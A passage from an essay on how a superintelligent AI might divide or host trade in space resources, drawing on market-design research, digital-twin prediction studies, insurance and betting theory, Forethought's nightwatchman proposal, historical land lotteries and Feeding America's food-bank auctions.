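The theorem limits real markets too. People in a hosted exchange can't type for 164 years either, so they will miss some complicated swaps that would have helped everyone involved. For a computer, 16 gigabytes is a small file, and Nisan and Segal consider computation the lesser obstacle in practice, because programs can find the best allocation of up to hundreds of items once they have the bids. An AI with an accurate model of each person wouldn't need them to communicate their preferences, and could find swaps that no market would. Its advantage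 over a hosted exchange depends on whether it can get such a model.

### What people can report

Wharton, at the University of Pennsylvania, is one of the business schools that assign courses by Budish's approximate equal-budget method. Before the school adopted it, Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested whether students could describe what they wanted well enough for the method to work. A student may have hundreds of millions of possible schedules and can't rank them all, so she reports limited information about her preferences and the software builds a ranking from it.

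The experimenters brought MBA students into a laboratory and had them report their real preferences over real courses. To test the reports, they then asked the students direct questions of the form "Do you prefer schedule A or schedule B?" and treated the answers as the truth. The students preferred the schedules they got from the new method to those from the old one, an auction with fake money, and there was less envy among them under the new method. The improvements were modest, and most but not all were statistically significant.

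Without students' mistakes in reporting their preferences, the improvement would have been substantially larger. Students had more trouble saying how much they preferred one course to another than ranking courses. They also found it somewhat hard to see how the method worked. Still, Wharton began using it in 2013. The share of students who called the allocation system effective rose from 24% in the old system's last year to 53% in the new system's first year, and the share who thought it allowed a fair allocation rose from 28% to 65%.

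This is good evidence that a computed allocation can beat a market with artificial money even when it works from flawed reports. But the students knew roughly what a marketing course was like, and a bad schedule lasts only a semester. Their difficulty in reporting how much they preferred one thing to another is also worrying, because Ana's 0.8 is that kind of information. If the AI knew only that she cares more about near resources than distant ones, her number could be anything from 0.5 to 1, and guesses near either end of that range would leave her worse off than no trade. Budish and Kessler could check their results by asking each student which schedule she liked better. Nobody could do the same for idealized preferences, because that would require asking an Ana who has thought about galaxies for a thousand years.

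### What models can predict

The AI could also try to predict what people would say. Researchers already attempt this with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In two early studies, the twins were 85% and 88% as accurate at predicting people's answers as the people themselves were at reproducing them later.

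Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, economic preferences, reasoning and other topics, which took people nearly two and a half hours on average. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and put the same questions to the twins. They compared these twins with models that had less information and with random answers.

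| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and her twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. A model can do well on this measure by always giving a typical answer. The correlation is more demanding, because it is high only if people who answer higher than other people have twins who answer higher than other twins.

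Predictions based on hundreds of personal answers were not significantly more accurate than predictions based on 14 demographic facts. The personal answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation between people. In a market like Ana's, an AI that trusted such weak predictions no more than it should would find roughly 4% of the gains from trade. If it trusted them more, it would start making trades that harm people. The twins also estimated the average human answer to a typical question only about as well as a survey of ten people would have.

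The newer *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would, using samples of their writing or their true personality scores. A low average error was again poor evidence that a model had captured the individual, because many models gave answers close to what would be expected of anyone. The clearest exceptions were for certain traits and certain models, especially GPT-4.

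All these systems are much weaker than the AI that the proposal imagines. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Peng and colleagues made their twins by adding a person's answers to the model's prompt. A superintelligent AI with far richer data might do much better, so these studies don't rule out individual prediction. But they show that a system can get a high accuracy score while capturing almost nothing about what sets one person apart, and a computed trade depends on that information.

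People's inconsistency also limits how well a model can predict their answers. In the second of the early studies, the twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% as accurate as people were when they answered the same questions again. So by the same measure, people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. Even a perfect model of Ana would sometimes give a range of answers to the same question, because her own answers would vary.

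### Present preferences and idealized ones

All this evidence is about what people want now. Defenders of computed trade can argue that market prices have the same limitation. When Ana sells her galaxies on the first day, the price reflects an opinion that she will later give up. If the goal is to satisfy idealized preferences, which the AI doesn't observe, a hosted exchange doesn't reveal them either.

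This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that markets measure what people would want on reflection. But the lack of information is a much bigger problem for computed trade. The AI can host an exchange without an estimate of what Ana would want on reflection. The exchange gives her what she agreed to, and its supporters can appeal to her consent even if she chose badly. The only justification for a computed trade is the estimate. If it's wrong, Ana may get a bundle that she doesn't want now and wouldn't want on reflection.

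Such an error would also be hard to detect. A Wharton student with a bad schedule can complain, and the school can check whether her complaint is justified. If Ana complains about a computed trade, the AI can reply that she would agree if she thought about it longer, and it would say this whether it was correct or mistaken. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more rational than the people they stood for and had ideological biases. A researcher who has the person's own answers can see that these are errors, but a designer modeling what Ana would think after long reflection could easily mistake them for wisdom.

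The defenders have a stronger case when the AI only has to correct factual mistakes. Suppose Ana wants a particular star because she believes it will last for billions of years, and the AI knows it will soon explode. The AI can be about as confident that she would change her mind as Yudkowsky is that Fred wants the box with the diamond in it. It can also check by telling her. As the extrapolation moves from correcting facts to predicting changes in what she cares about, the AI has less and less to check it against.

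### Which idealized Ana

An AI that could predict people perfectly would still have to decide which version of Ana to predict. She might study ethics alone for ten years, talk things over with her family, or move to a distant planet and think there. Any of these would leave her better informed and more reflective, but she might end up at 0.8 after her studies and at 0.3 after the planet. Even the order in which she hears two arguments might change the number.

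Yudkowsky accepts that this happens. He imagines educating Fred, a hunter-gatherer, until Fred could write the code for a friendly AI, and thinks different possible Freds would probably write different AIs. A person's wish to be better can widen the differences, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become has left many other decisions open too. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people growing up together, rather than rely on what someone would become "in a padded cell". That is sensible, but it is already a choice of procedure that will change what some people turn out to want.

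Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that a person can't forever aim to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions. She has to create herself, often here and now. If that's right, better prediction would solve only some of the AI's difficulty. It would help if the AI didn't know what Ana would conclude after ten years of study. But the AI may know exactly what she would conclude after studying and exactly what she would conclude on the planet, and there may be no further fact, in a brain scan or anywhere else, about which conclusion is really hers.

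In either case the AI ends up with several possible versions of Ana but has to buy a single bundle. Suppose it gives equal weight to 0.8 and 0.3, with the prices still at 1.1 and 0.9.

| The AI buys for | Ana's utility if 0.8 is right | Ana's utility if 0.3 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.574 | 0.317 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.568 |
| The average, 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Averaging maximizes the expected logarithm of her utility, and it leaves her with exactly the equal share she started with. So if the AI must assign everything at once, the best it can do for this Ana is not to trade. If it gave 0.8 a weight of 80%, the average would be 0.7 and she would trade part of the way, ending with 0.559 if 0.8 is right and 0.405 if it isn't.

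If the AI is unsure what one agreed procedure would produce, the weights are probabilities, and more evidence could improve them. If the possible Anas come from different procedures, the weights are how much each procedure should count, which is a moral question the designers have to settle. They could let Ana choose the procedure herself, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should extrapolate people as they wish it to. This gives present-day Ana a say, but she would be choosing with little idea of where each procedure leads, and after reflection she might have chosen a different one.

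The AI could also buy only what every version of Ana would want. At these prices, both versions want at least 0.273 of the near resources and 0.222 of the distant ones, which together cost exactly half her budget. The AI could assign her those straight away and leave the other half as an unspent claim. The claim's value to her depends on what she can learn before she spends it and on prices at that time. If the AI did this for everyone, it would depart from the original design, which divides everything at launch.

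## How much the traders know when they trade

Both designs give owners better information before they give anything away. Idealized Ana is better informed by definition, and in a hosted exchange Ana can ask the AI about a star before she buys it. Better information usually leads to better trades, but it can also make insurance impossible, because if everyone knows which house will burn down, nobody will sell its owner a policy at a price worth paying.

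Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a world with a single good, corn, where people trade claims that pay out only if a particular state of the world occurs. If someone announces the state before trading opens, people whose claims happen to pay become richer, the rest become poorer, and the two groups can no longer insure each other. People who dislike risk would therefore pay a "knowledgeable outsider" to keep quiet until they had traded. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with seeing the possibility first and gives a real example. In a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% of those interviewed turned down a free genetic test, and one reason they gave was that they might lose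 their health insurance.

News does no harm if it arrives after people have traded, because they have already insured themselves. News is also useful when people can still change what they produce. An AI that knows which design of interstellar probe will fail ought to say so, or people will build the wrong one. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to insure one another. Under some conditions, society is better off without the information, even if it is free and accurate.

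An AI that gives its hypothetical traders full information before they trade therefore removes every trade meant to share a risk. Trades based on different tastes remain. The equal split reduces the loss, because everyone starts with the same fraction of every star, so news that one star will explode makes nobody poorer than anyone else. But people still have reasons to trade before they know what will happen, because some mind risk more than others, and some care more about having resources in one outcome than in another.

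### Deals that people can only make early

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three kinds of deal that people can make only while something is still uncertain. The uncertainty may be about who will own most of the resources, how much there will be to own, or which moral or theoretical view is right. None of these deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds.

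The example of uncertainty about who will own most is a race between the United States and China. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a lead so large that it could take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries have logarithmic utility, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so the gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each country 5,000.

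The gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win. Forethought measures this gain by giving each country just enough units to make it indifferent between those units and the gamble, then counting how many of the 10,000 units are left.

| Chance that the US wins | Units left over |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Waiting lowers the expected surplus whatever the starting odds, because news that makes the race more even adds less to the surplus than equally likely news that makes it more lopsided takes away.

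An equal split is this same deal made on behalf of everyone, which is a reason to agree on one early, whichever design follows. But the large gain depends on assuming logarithmic utility. Someone who values every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units, so she would narrowly turn down a guaranteed 5,000. A person who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds may well value resources this way.

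Even after an equal split, people may not know how much there is to own. In another of Forethought's examples, applied here to Ana and Ben, the total is either 200 units or 20, with equal probability, and each of them owns half. Ben values every unit equally, while Ana has logarithmic utility, so she values an extra unit more when she has fewer. They agree that she will pay him 30 units if the total is 200, and he will pay her 8 if it is 20.

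| | If the total is 200 | If the total is 20 | Worth as a guaranteed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Ana with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |
| Ben without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Ben with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |

If the AI announces the total before they trade, Ana and Ben won't make the deal. Ana won't hand over 30 units if the total is 200, and Ben won't hand over 8 if it is 20.

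People could also make a deal that depends on the answer to a moral question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that if so, each unit of resources can do 100 times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, while her trading partner values resources the same either way. Both start with 50 units. He agrees to give her all 50 of his units if this view turns out to be right, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it turns out to be wrong. The expected good she does, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040, and the expected value of his holdings rises from 50 to 50.4.

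In a large market Ava could do even better, but she could multiply her expected impact by at most about ten, however much good a unit might do in the unlikely case. She is staking her resources on an outcome with a one-in-ten chance, so each unit can return at most ten if that outcome occurs. The parties also need someone to declare the answer, and Forethought suggests an AI model that they choose in advance. If the traders are idealized owners who have already reflected long enough to know the answer, they have no reason to make this deal.

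### Full information or a veil of ignorance

The designers could keep these trades by placing the hypothetical traders behind a veil of ignorance. The traders would know what galaxies are like and what they want from them, but not whether the total was 200 or 20. Dworkin's imaginary insurance market relies on this kind of veil.

The losers then have a complaint. Suppose the AI knows that the total is 20. It works out that Ana and Ben would have made their deal if they hadn't known the total, so it gives Ana 18 units and Ben 2. Ben never agreed to gamble, and the AI knew when it made the transfer that he would lose. In a hosted exchange he would at least have taken the risk himself. The AI can answer that the rule was good for Ben before the total was known, because he would have received 130 units if the total had been 200. But this answer is much more convincing if people adopted the rule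 before anyone, including the AI, knew whom it would hurt.

The veil also makes the result of the envy test depend on when it is applied. With equal budgets and market prices, Ana and Ben would trade more than they do in the table. Ben would get about 133 units and Ana about 67 if the total is 200, and Ana would get all 20 if the total is 20. Before anyone knows the total, neither prefers the other's bundle. Once they know it, Ana envies Ben if it is 200, and Ben envies Ana if it is 20. Without the deal they would hold equal amounts in both cases, and neither would envy the other. The designers therefore have to decide whether a division must be envy-free before the total is known or after.

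A more defensible compromise is for the traders to know exactly what the AI knows. If the AI can't tell what the total will be, it can write a contingent contract between Ana and Ben and settle it later, and nobody can accuse it of arranging a loss it foresaw. The traders can't insure against anything the AI has already worked out. That might be a lot for a very capable AI, but much about the distant future should remain uncertain even to it.

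In a hosted exchange, traders will know different amounts, which creates another problem. Hirshleifer showed that private knowledge can be very profitable for one person even when it's useless to the community. In his example, everyone has claims to 200 units of corn if one state of the world occurs and 80 units if another does. If only one person knows that the first state will occur, he can sell his claims to the 80 units, which he knows are worthless, and buy claims to another 133 units in the first state. All of his gain comes from other people. If Ben has a better AI adviser than Ana, he could keep doing this to her, and both of them would have a reason to spend resources on finding things out slightly sooner.

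The AI hosting the exchange could stop this by publishing what it knows to everyone at once. But if it publishes before people have insured themselves, they can no longer insure against what it reveals. It would do better to open a market in contingent contracts first and publish afterwards. People would then sign contracts while the AI withheld relevant facts from them, which weakens the claim that hosted exchange rests on informed consent.

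### Bets on mistaken beliefs

Ana and Ben's insurance deal works even though they agree about the odds. Other trades happen only because people disagree. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades that look identical in the standard economic model. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana, and they swap because one prefers apples and the other bananas. In the second, two people each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. One thinks the probability is two thirds, and the other one third. In both trades, each person expects to gain by the same amount. But at least one of the beliefs about oil must be wrong, which can't be said of a taste for apples.

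Forbidding all trade between people with different beliefs would go too far. Suppose a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of earning $10 million, and an investor thinks the chance is 30%. She doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own money, so he invests it in return for half the profit. He comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of success is more than one in six. They could still want the deal if they both believed 90% or both believed 30%, because it is worthwhile due to his greater willingness to bear the risk.

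A change passes the no-betting criterion if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The start-up passes, but the oil bet fails because no single probability lets both people expect to gain. The shared belief doesn't have to be one that anybody holds, so once people have agreed to a trade, an AI that knows their tastes can check whether it is merely a bet without finding out what they believe.

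An AI needs this test if it computes trades from people's present beliefs, but not if it gives its hypothetical traders full information, because then they have no false beliefs to bet on. Suppose one person is certain that long reflection will vindicate her religion and another is certain that it won't. Each would gladly bet everything they own, and by arranging the bet the AI would leave one of them with nothing. Hirshleifer pointed out that people who disagree may also spend too much on settling the question. In his example, several owners, each convinced that their horse is the fastest, jointly stage a $100 race even though knowing the answer is worth only $5 to society.

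A hosted exchange could apply the test too, by refusing to register contracts that fail it. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) gives some support for this kind of rule. It describes circumstances in which, by its own measure of welfare, restricting financial markets is desirable when people's beliefs differ.

The test misses some bad trades. It would pass the start-up deal even if the true chance of success were one in a hundred. It may also block some good trades. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test might be too narrow for people who don't hold precise probabilities. Hardly anyone has precise probabilities about distant galaxies, so this is a bigger problem for trade in space resources than for bets on oil.

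### What happens to poor forecasters

If the rules allow bets, resources move towards the people who forecast well. Suppose Ana thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening and Ben thinks 30%. They have equal budgets and logarithmic utility, and they buy claims that pay if the event happens and claims that pay if it doesn't. The arithmetic is the same as for near and distant resources, with probabilities in place of tastes. Ana spends 0.9 of her budget on claims that pay if the event happens, and Ben spends 0.3 of his. If it happens, she owns 0.9/1.2 = 75% of the resources and he owns 25%. If it doesn't, she owns 0.1/0.8 = 12.5%.

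Suppose they bet on ten events like this one, nine of which happen, and neither learns anything along the way. Ben ends up with about 1/2,800 of their combined resources.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in any Pareto-efficient allocation, whether a person's share lasts or shrinks to nothing in the long run depends entirely on her patience and her beliefs. Other things being equal, people who learn from evidence and whose initial beliefs did not rule out the truth have an advantage. This holds if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome. With incomplete markets, other preferences can matter too, and accurate forecasters don't necessarily win.

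People with accurate beliefs would control more of the future, even though being good at forecasting doesn't make someone's values any better. A person whose only fault was overconfidence could lose nearly all of her influence. The theorem covers every allocation that is efficient by people's own beliefs, so a computed trade based on those beliefs would have the same problem as a market.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a closely related result for a machine that acts for two parties with different values and beliefs. For the machine's policy to be Pareto efficient when each party judges it by their own beliefs, the weight on each party's utility cannot stay fixed. The machine has to multiply it by the probability that party gave to what the machine then observes. If the weights start at 0.5 each, and the parties gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to an event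 that happens, the products are 0.45 and 0.15. As shares of their total, the new weights are 75% and 25%, the same as Ana's and Ben's shares in the market.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that has to divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27. A robot that gave their utilities fixed weights could not carry out this plan, and every plan it could carry out would be worse for at least one of them.

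This plan fails the no-betting criterion. Whatever the true chance of red is, one person gets the whole cake and the other gets none, so the value of the cake to the two of them adds up to 30. Cutting it in half gives a total of 40, so no shared belief about the chance of red could make both of them prefer the bet.

The case for Critch's rule is strongest when the parties must agree before the machine can exist, as with two countries that could each build their own AI. If they disagree about the facts, both will want bets on those facts in the agreement, and leaving those bets out makes the agreement less attractive. An AI that already decides for everyone has less reason to give people bets that it expects some of them to regret. The rule also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change its mind. Critch lists honest reporting as an open problem, because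 parties might gain by misstating their beliefs. If the parties hold the same beliefs, the weights the rule gives them never change.

### A fixed plan can respond to events

The policy of Critch's machine specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations. A computed trade can take the same form. For example, it can give Ana 70 units if the total turns out to be 200, and 18 if it turns out to be 20. The AI would still calculate everything once, at launch, but people's holdings would depend on what happened later. So it's a mistake to object that a single calculation must ignore everything people learn afterwards.

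A computed plan might cover more contingencies than a hosted exchange. In an exchange, somebody has to think of each contingency and find a partner to trade with. Hirshleifer thought that the huge number of contingencies, and the cost of setting up a market for each, would leave people unable to insure against many risks. An AI that worked out the contracts itself would avoid much of this cost.

But the plan's responses are still fixed, and they cover only events that the AI's model allowed for. If the plan uses people's own beliefs, someone who gave an event no chance has her weight multiplied by zero when it happens, and no later success can raise it. The believer who was certain about her religion would lose everything when the AI announced its conclusion, even if she then changed her mind. A cap on how much of her claim she could stake, which Forethought suggests for early deals, would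 leave her with something.

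## How a hosted exchange would run, and how well real exchange performs

A hosted exchange doesn't need a plan that covers every event, because people can sign new contracts when something unexpected happens. The AI records titles, enforces contracts, helps traders find each other, checks that they deliver what they promised, and stops people from using property in ways the rules forbid. How well the exchange serves people depends on how well the AI does these jobs and on how reliably trade among actual people moves resources to better uses.

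### The host's tasks

Suppose Ana offers Ben her claim to a distant star in exchange for a piece of land near her family. The AI has to confirm that she owns the claim and hasn't already sold it. To make that possible, the rules must define what a claim to a star includes. It might cover the star's planets, its energy output, or the right to dismantle it, and people will dispute anything the rules leave out.

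Ana also has to find Ben, because barter requires somebody who owns what she wants and wants what she owns. The AI could spare her this search by issuing a currency, so that she can sell to one person and buy from another. It could also search everyone's offers for chains of swaps, such as Ana's star going to Ben, Ben's moon to Carol, and Carol's land to Ana. Finding these chains is a small version of computed trade, but the AI works from offers that people have actually made.

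Swaps of titles are easy to enforce, because the AI can change all the entries in the register at once. Promises are harder to enforce. If Ben's side of a trade is a promise to keep the valley beside Ana's house wild for a thousand years, the AI has to watch the valley, decide whether a new footpath breaks the promise, and, if it does, choose whether Ben must compensate her or remove the path. Bans need even more monitoring, because the AI can enforce a rule against torture only if it can inspect what happens on everyone's property, including that of people who never trade.

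### Enforcement at a distance

Courts on Earth mostly punish people after they break the rules. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that this can't work between galaxies. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would rather build up its own defences than spend resources on a distant war.

Contracts have the same problem. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl on his computers. From far away, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so Earl can't easily check which one Andy is running. If he learns two million years later that Andy cheated, he can stop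 making hedonium, but Andy will already have had two million years of it.

Forethought's solution is to send the enforcer along with the settlers, an idea mentioned in passing in *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor new industry and new AIs that might threaten its position, and it would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself.

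Its main job would be to prevent a few very serious harms. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, wasting resources in a race to claim more, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that could destroy the universe. One speculative danger is vacuum decay, which would destroy every particle inside a bubble growing at the speed of light. People in different star systems could also choose to have nightwatchmen enforce their contracts. The one in Andromeda could then inspect Andy's computers from the first day, without waiting for a complaint from Earl.

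A computed trade would need similar guards, because a title to a galaxy is worth little if the neighbours can take it. A hosted exchange also needs the guards to track changes of ownership. Ana could sell a galaxy to Ben on Earth and also to somebody in Andromeda before news of either sale reached the other buyer. The AI could rule that a sale takes effect only when the nightwatchman in that galaxy records it, but Ben might then wait millions of years to learn whether he owns what he paid for. Anyone able to forge a message about a sale could also steal a galaxy.

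Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal. The nightwatchmen would lock in a set of rules, which could block moral and social progress if they were too broad and too hard to change. People could evade rules that were too narrow and rewrite rules that were too easy to change. The nightwatchmen could accept updates from a legitimate authority, such as a new ban approved by a vote, and Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection. Identical nightwatchmen could also all have the same bug. Giving them different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one is faulty, and a single failure might let a colony destroy everything within its reach.

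The surveillance would be extensive too, possibly covering every large industrial facility in every star system, and some people would find that incompatible with freedom or privacy. To limit this, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nobody would prevent astronomical suffering inside a galaxy. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

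Those guarantees look harder to get when the nightwatchmen also enforce contracts. Engineers might be able to specify in advance what counts as seizing a star, but people can put almost anything into a contract. A nightwatchman would have to judge, for example, whether a slightly altered copy of Earl is still Earl. Each of billions of contracts would give it another reason to inspect and intervene. A hosted exchange could keep its nightwatchmen simpler by having them enforce only transfers of title, but it would lose trades like Earl and Andy's.

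### The claim that trade corrects the starting point

If trade worked perfectly, the initial division of resources would matter much less. Goldstein and Salib make this argument about space, in reply to writers on the far future who worry that whoever reaches a star first will own it forever. They argue that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, "irrespective of who had them first". Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource to wait for a better price gives other people a reason to invent a substitute.

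The theory behind this is the Coase theorem. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone is fully informed, people will trade until no further trade would benefit everyone involved, whoever owned what at the start. Real bargaining is costly, but Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it much cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and make promises that others can rely on.

Goldstein and Salib are less keen on equal allocation. Dividing a resource into very many pieces makes it hard to reassemble, and the owner of the last piece a buyer needs can refuse to sell until the buyer hands over most of his profit. If eight billion people each owned an equal slice of every galaxy, someone who wanted one whole galaxy would have to buy from everyone else. They think that clear, individual, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if people get them by arriving first.

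In a market, the person who "values a resource most" is the one who will pay most for it, which depends partly on how rich she is. Suppose Ana starts with 90% of both the near and the distant resources and Ben with 10%, and their tastes are the same as before, with Ben caring much more about the distant ones. After they trade at market prices, Ana owns 96% of the near resources and 72% of the distant ones. With equal budgets, Ben would have had 78% of the distant ones. Both outcomes are efficient, but the starting shares determine who gets most of the distant resources. Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient outcome can be bad for welfare when wealth is unequal, and they would correct it with taxes and transfers. Their argument therefore supports allowing trade after an equal split, and its only reason against splitting equally is the disadvantage of dividing resources into small pieces.

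They also point to gains that don't depend on people wanting different things. If reflection gave Ana the same tastes as Ben, they would have nothing to swap, but one could specialize in rocket engines and the other in turning matter into computers. Both would end up with more, because specializing would save time and every year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach. A single calculation that only divides existing resources would miss these gains, while a hosted exchange would let people find them as they went.

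Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a perfectly informed AI planner could beat a market, because in theory a competitive market is already Pareto efficient. Their argument compares the planner with a market that has no failures. We need evidence to know how close actual markets come to this efficiency and how long they take.

### The Georgia land lotteries

The US state of Georgia gave away almost three quarters of its land in eight lotteries in the early nineteenth century, after driving out the Creek and Cherokee people. After two scandals over corrupt land deals, politicians wanted a method that nobody could rig. Surveyors divided each area into parcels of equal size. Officials put the names of eligible people into one barrel and slips for the parcels into another, adding enough blank slips to match the number of names. Most eligible people were white men who met a residency requirement,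 but widows and orphans could enter too. Winners didn't have to live on their land and could sell it immediately.

The parcels ranged from 40 acres in one area to 490 in another, and surveyors often set the size with little knowledge of the land. In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) used this variation to test how quickly trade corrected mistakes in parcel size. They compared farms in areas with different parcel sizes, and compared the lottery land with nearby land that people had acquired in other ways.

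Trade corrected the mistakes very slowly. On one page of the tax records for Lowndes County, where the parcels were 490 acres, seven of the twenty local farms were still exactly that size ten years after the lottery, and another nine were simple multiples or fractions of it. Across the lottery area as a whole, the original parcel size predicted the average farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years. The effect then faded, and it disappeared only after 150 years. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the badly sized parcels made land about 20% less valuable in 1880. (They mark the 2014 version of their paper as preliminary.)

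Selling a single parcel was fairly easy, and the early market was active, but changing the size of a farm was much harder. A farmer who wanted 50% more land had to persuade a neighbour to sell adjoining land, which might leave the neighbour with a farm of the wrong size. When many farms filled a grid, nobody could resize one without affecting others.

The study is therefore better evidence about badly chosen units than about badly chosen owners. *Peopling the Land by Lottery?* (Weiman 1991) describes how large slaveholders bought the best cotton land, often before they settled there, and pushed small farming households onto poorer soil. The lottery gave ordinary entrants similar chances, but some buyers brought far more wealth to the market than others.

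Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Akee (2009) compared land belonging to the Agua Caliente people in Palm Springs, California, with neighbouring land that could be sold freely. After the rules on selling and leasing the Agua Caliente land changed in 1959, the number and value of homes on the two kinds of land converged over about 40 years. But in Ohio, where some land began as irregular private claims and the rest as rectangles, the difference has lasted. Romer reports in *The Lasting Effect of the Initial Allocation of Land* that it still affects how well people use the land.

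Starting with a few large owners can also do lasting damage. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* (Smith, 2024) finds that land is worth 4.5% less today in places where ownership was more concentrated at first. Smith attributes this to large owners who rented out their land for a share of the crop, which discouraged investment. The effects have shrunk to between 23% and 64% of their historical size, so trade and time have corrected part of the problem. But the remaining effects are evidence against the view that letting the first arrivals keep everything does little harm.

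A delay of 150 years is short compared with the lifetime of a star, so these results might be encouraging for hosted exchange unless people make their important decisions in the first few decades. The designers could avoid much of the trouble by choosing better units. Instead of a slice of every star, each person could receive the same budget and bid for whole stars, as the survivors do in Dworkin's clamshell auction. Bleakley and Ferrie mention another approach, used in reallocating radio frequencies. Broadcasters hold a right to an amount of bandwidth rather than to particular frequencies, so no single broadcaster can block a rearrangement. A claim to a certain amount of starlight, from no particular star, would work similarly.

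### Food banks and an internal currency

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it kept a queue. The food bank that had received the least relative to the number of poor people in its area got the next offer, and had four to six hours to accept or refuse. This gave each food bank about the right weight of food, but often the wrong kind. The food bank in Idaho was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. ("I'm sick of potatoes", its director said, as the economist Canice Prendergast recalls in KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).)

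*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes in detail a replacement that Prendergast helped design. Each food bank receives an internal currency called shares, in proportion to the need in its area. Feeding America offers about 50 truckloads a day, and food banks submit sealed bids in two daily auctions. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, using the same measure of need. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest and can bid jointly for a truckload. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food nobody wants. Shares have no use outside the system, and nobody can buy them with dollars.

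The prices revealed preferences that Feeding America hadn't known about. One pound of cereal cost the same as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had plenty of produce from other donors. Food banks with good supplies of their own bought smaller amounts of expensive food and often left some shares unspent. This kept prices lower for the others, who got 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than the old system would have given them. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* estimates that donations also grew by roughly 100 million pounds of food around the time of the change, though the auctions may not have caused all of the increase.

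Some of those involved had strongly opposed the idea. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan, told Prendergast that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's keenest users. Feeding America set up a committee to hear complaints of unfair treatment, and it received none in the years Prendergast studied. The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

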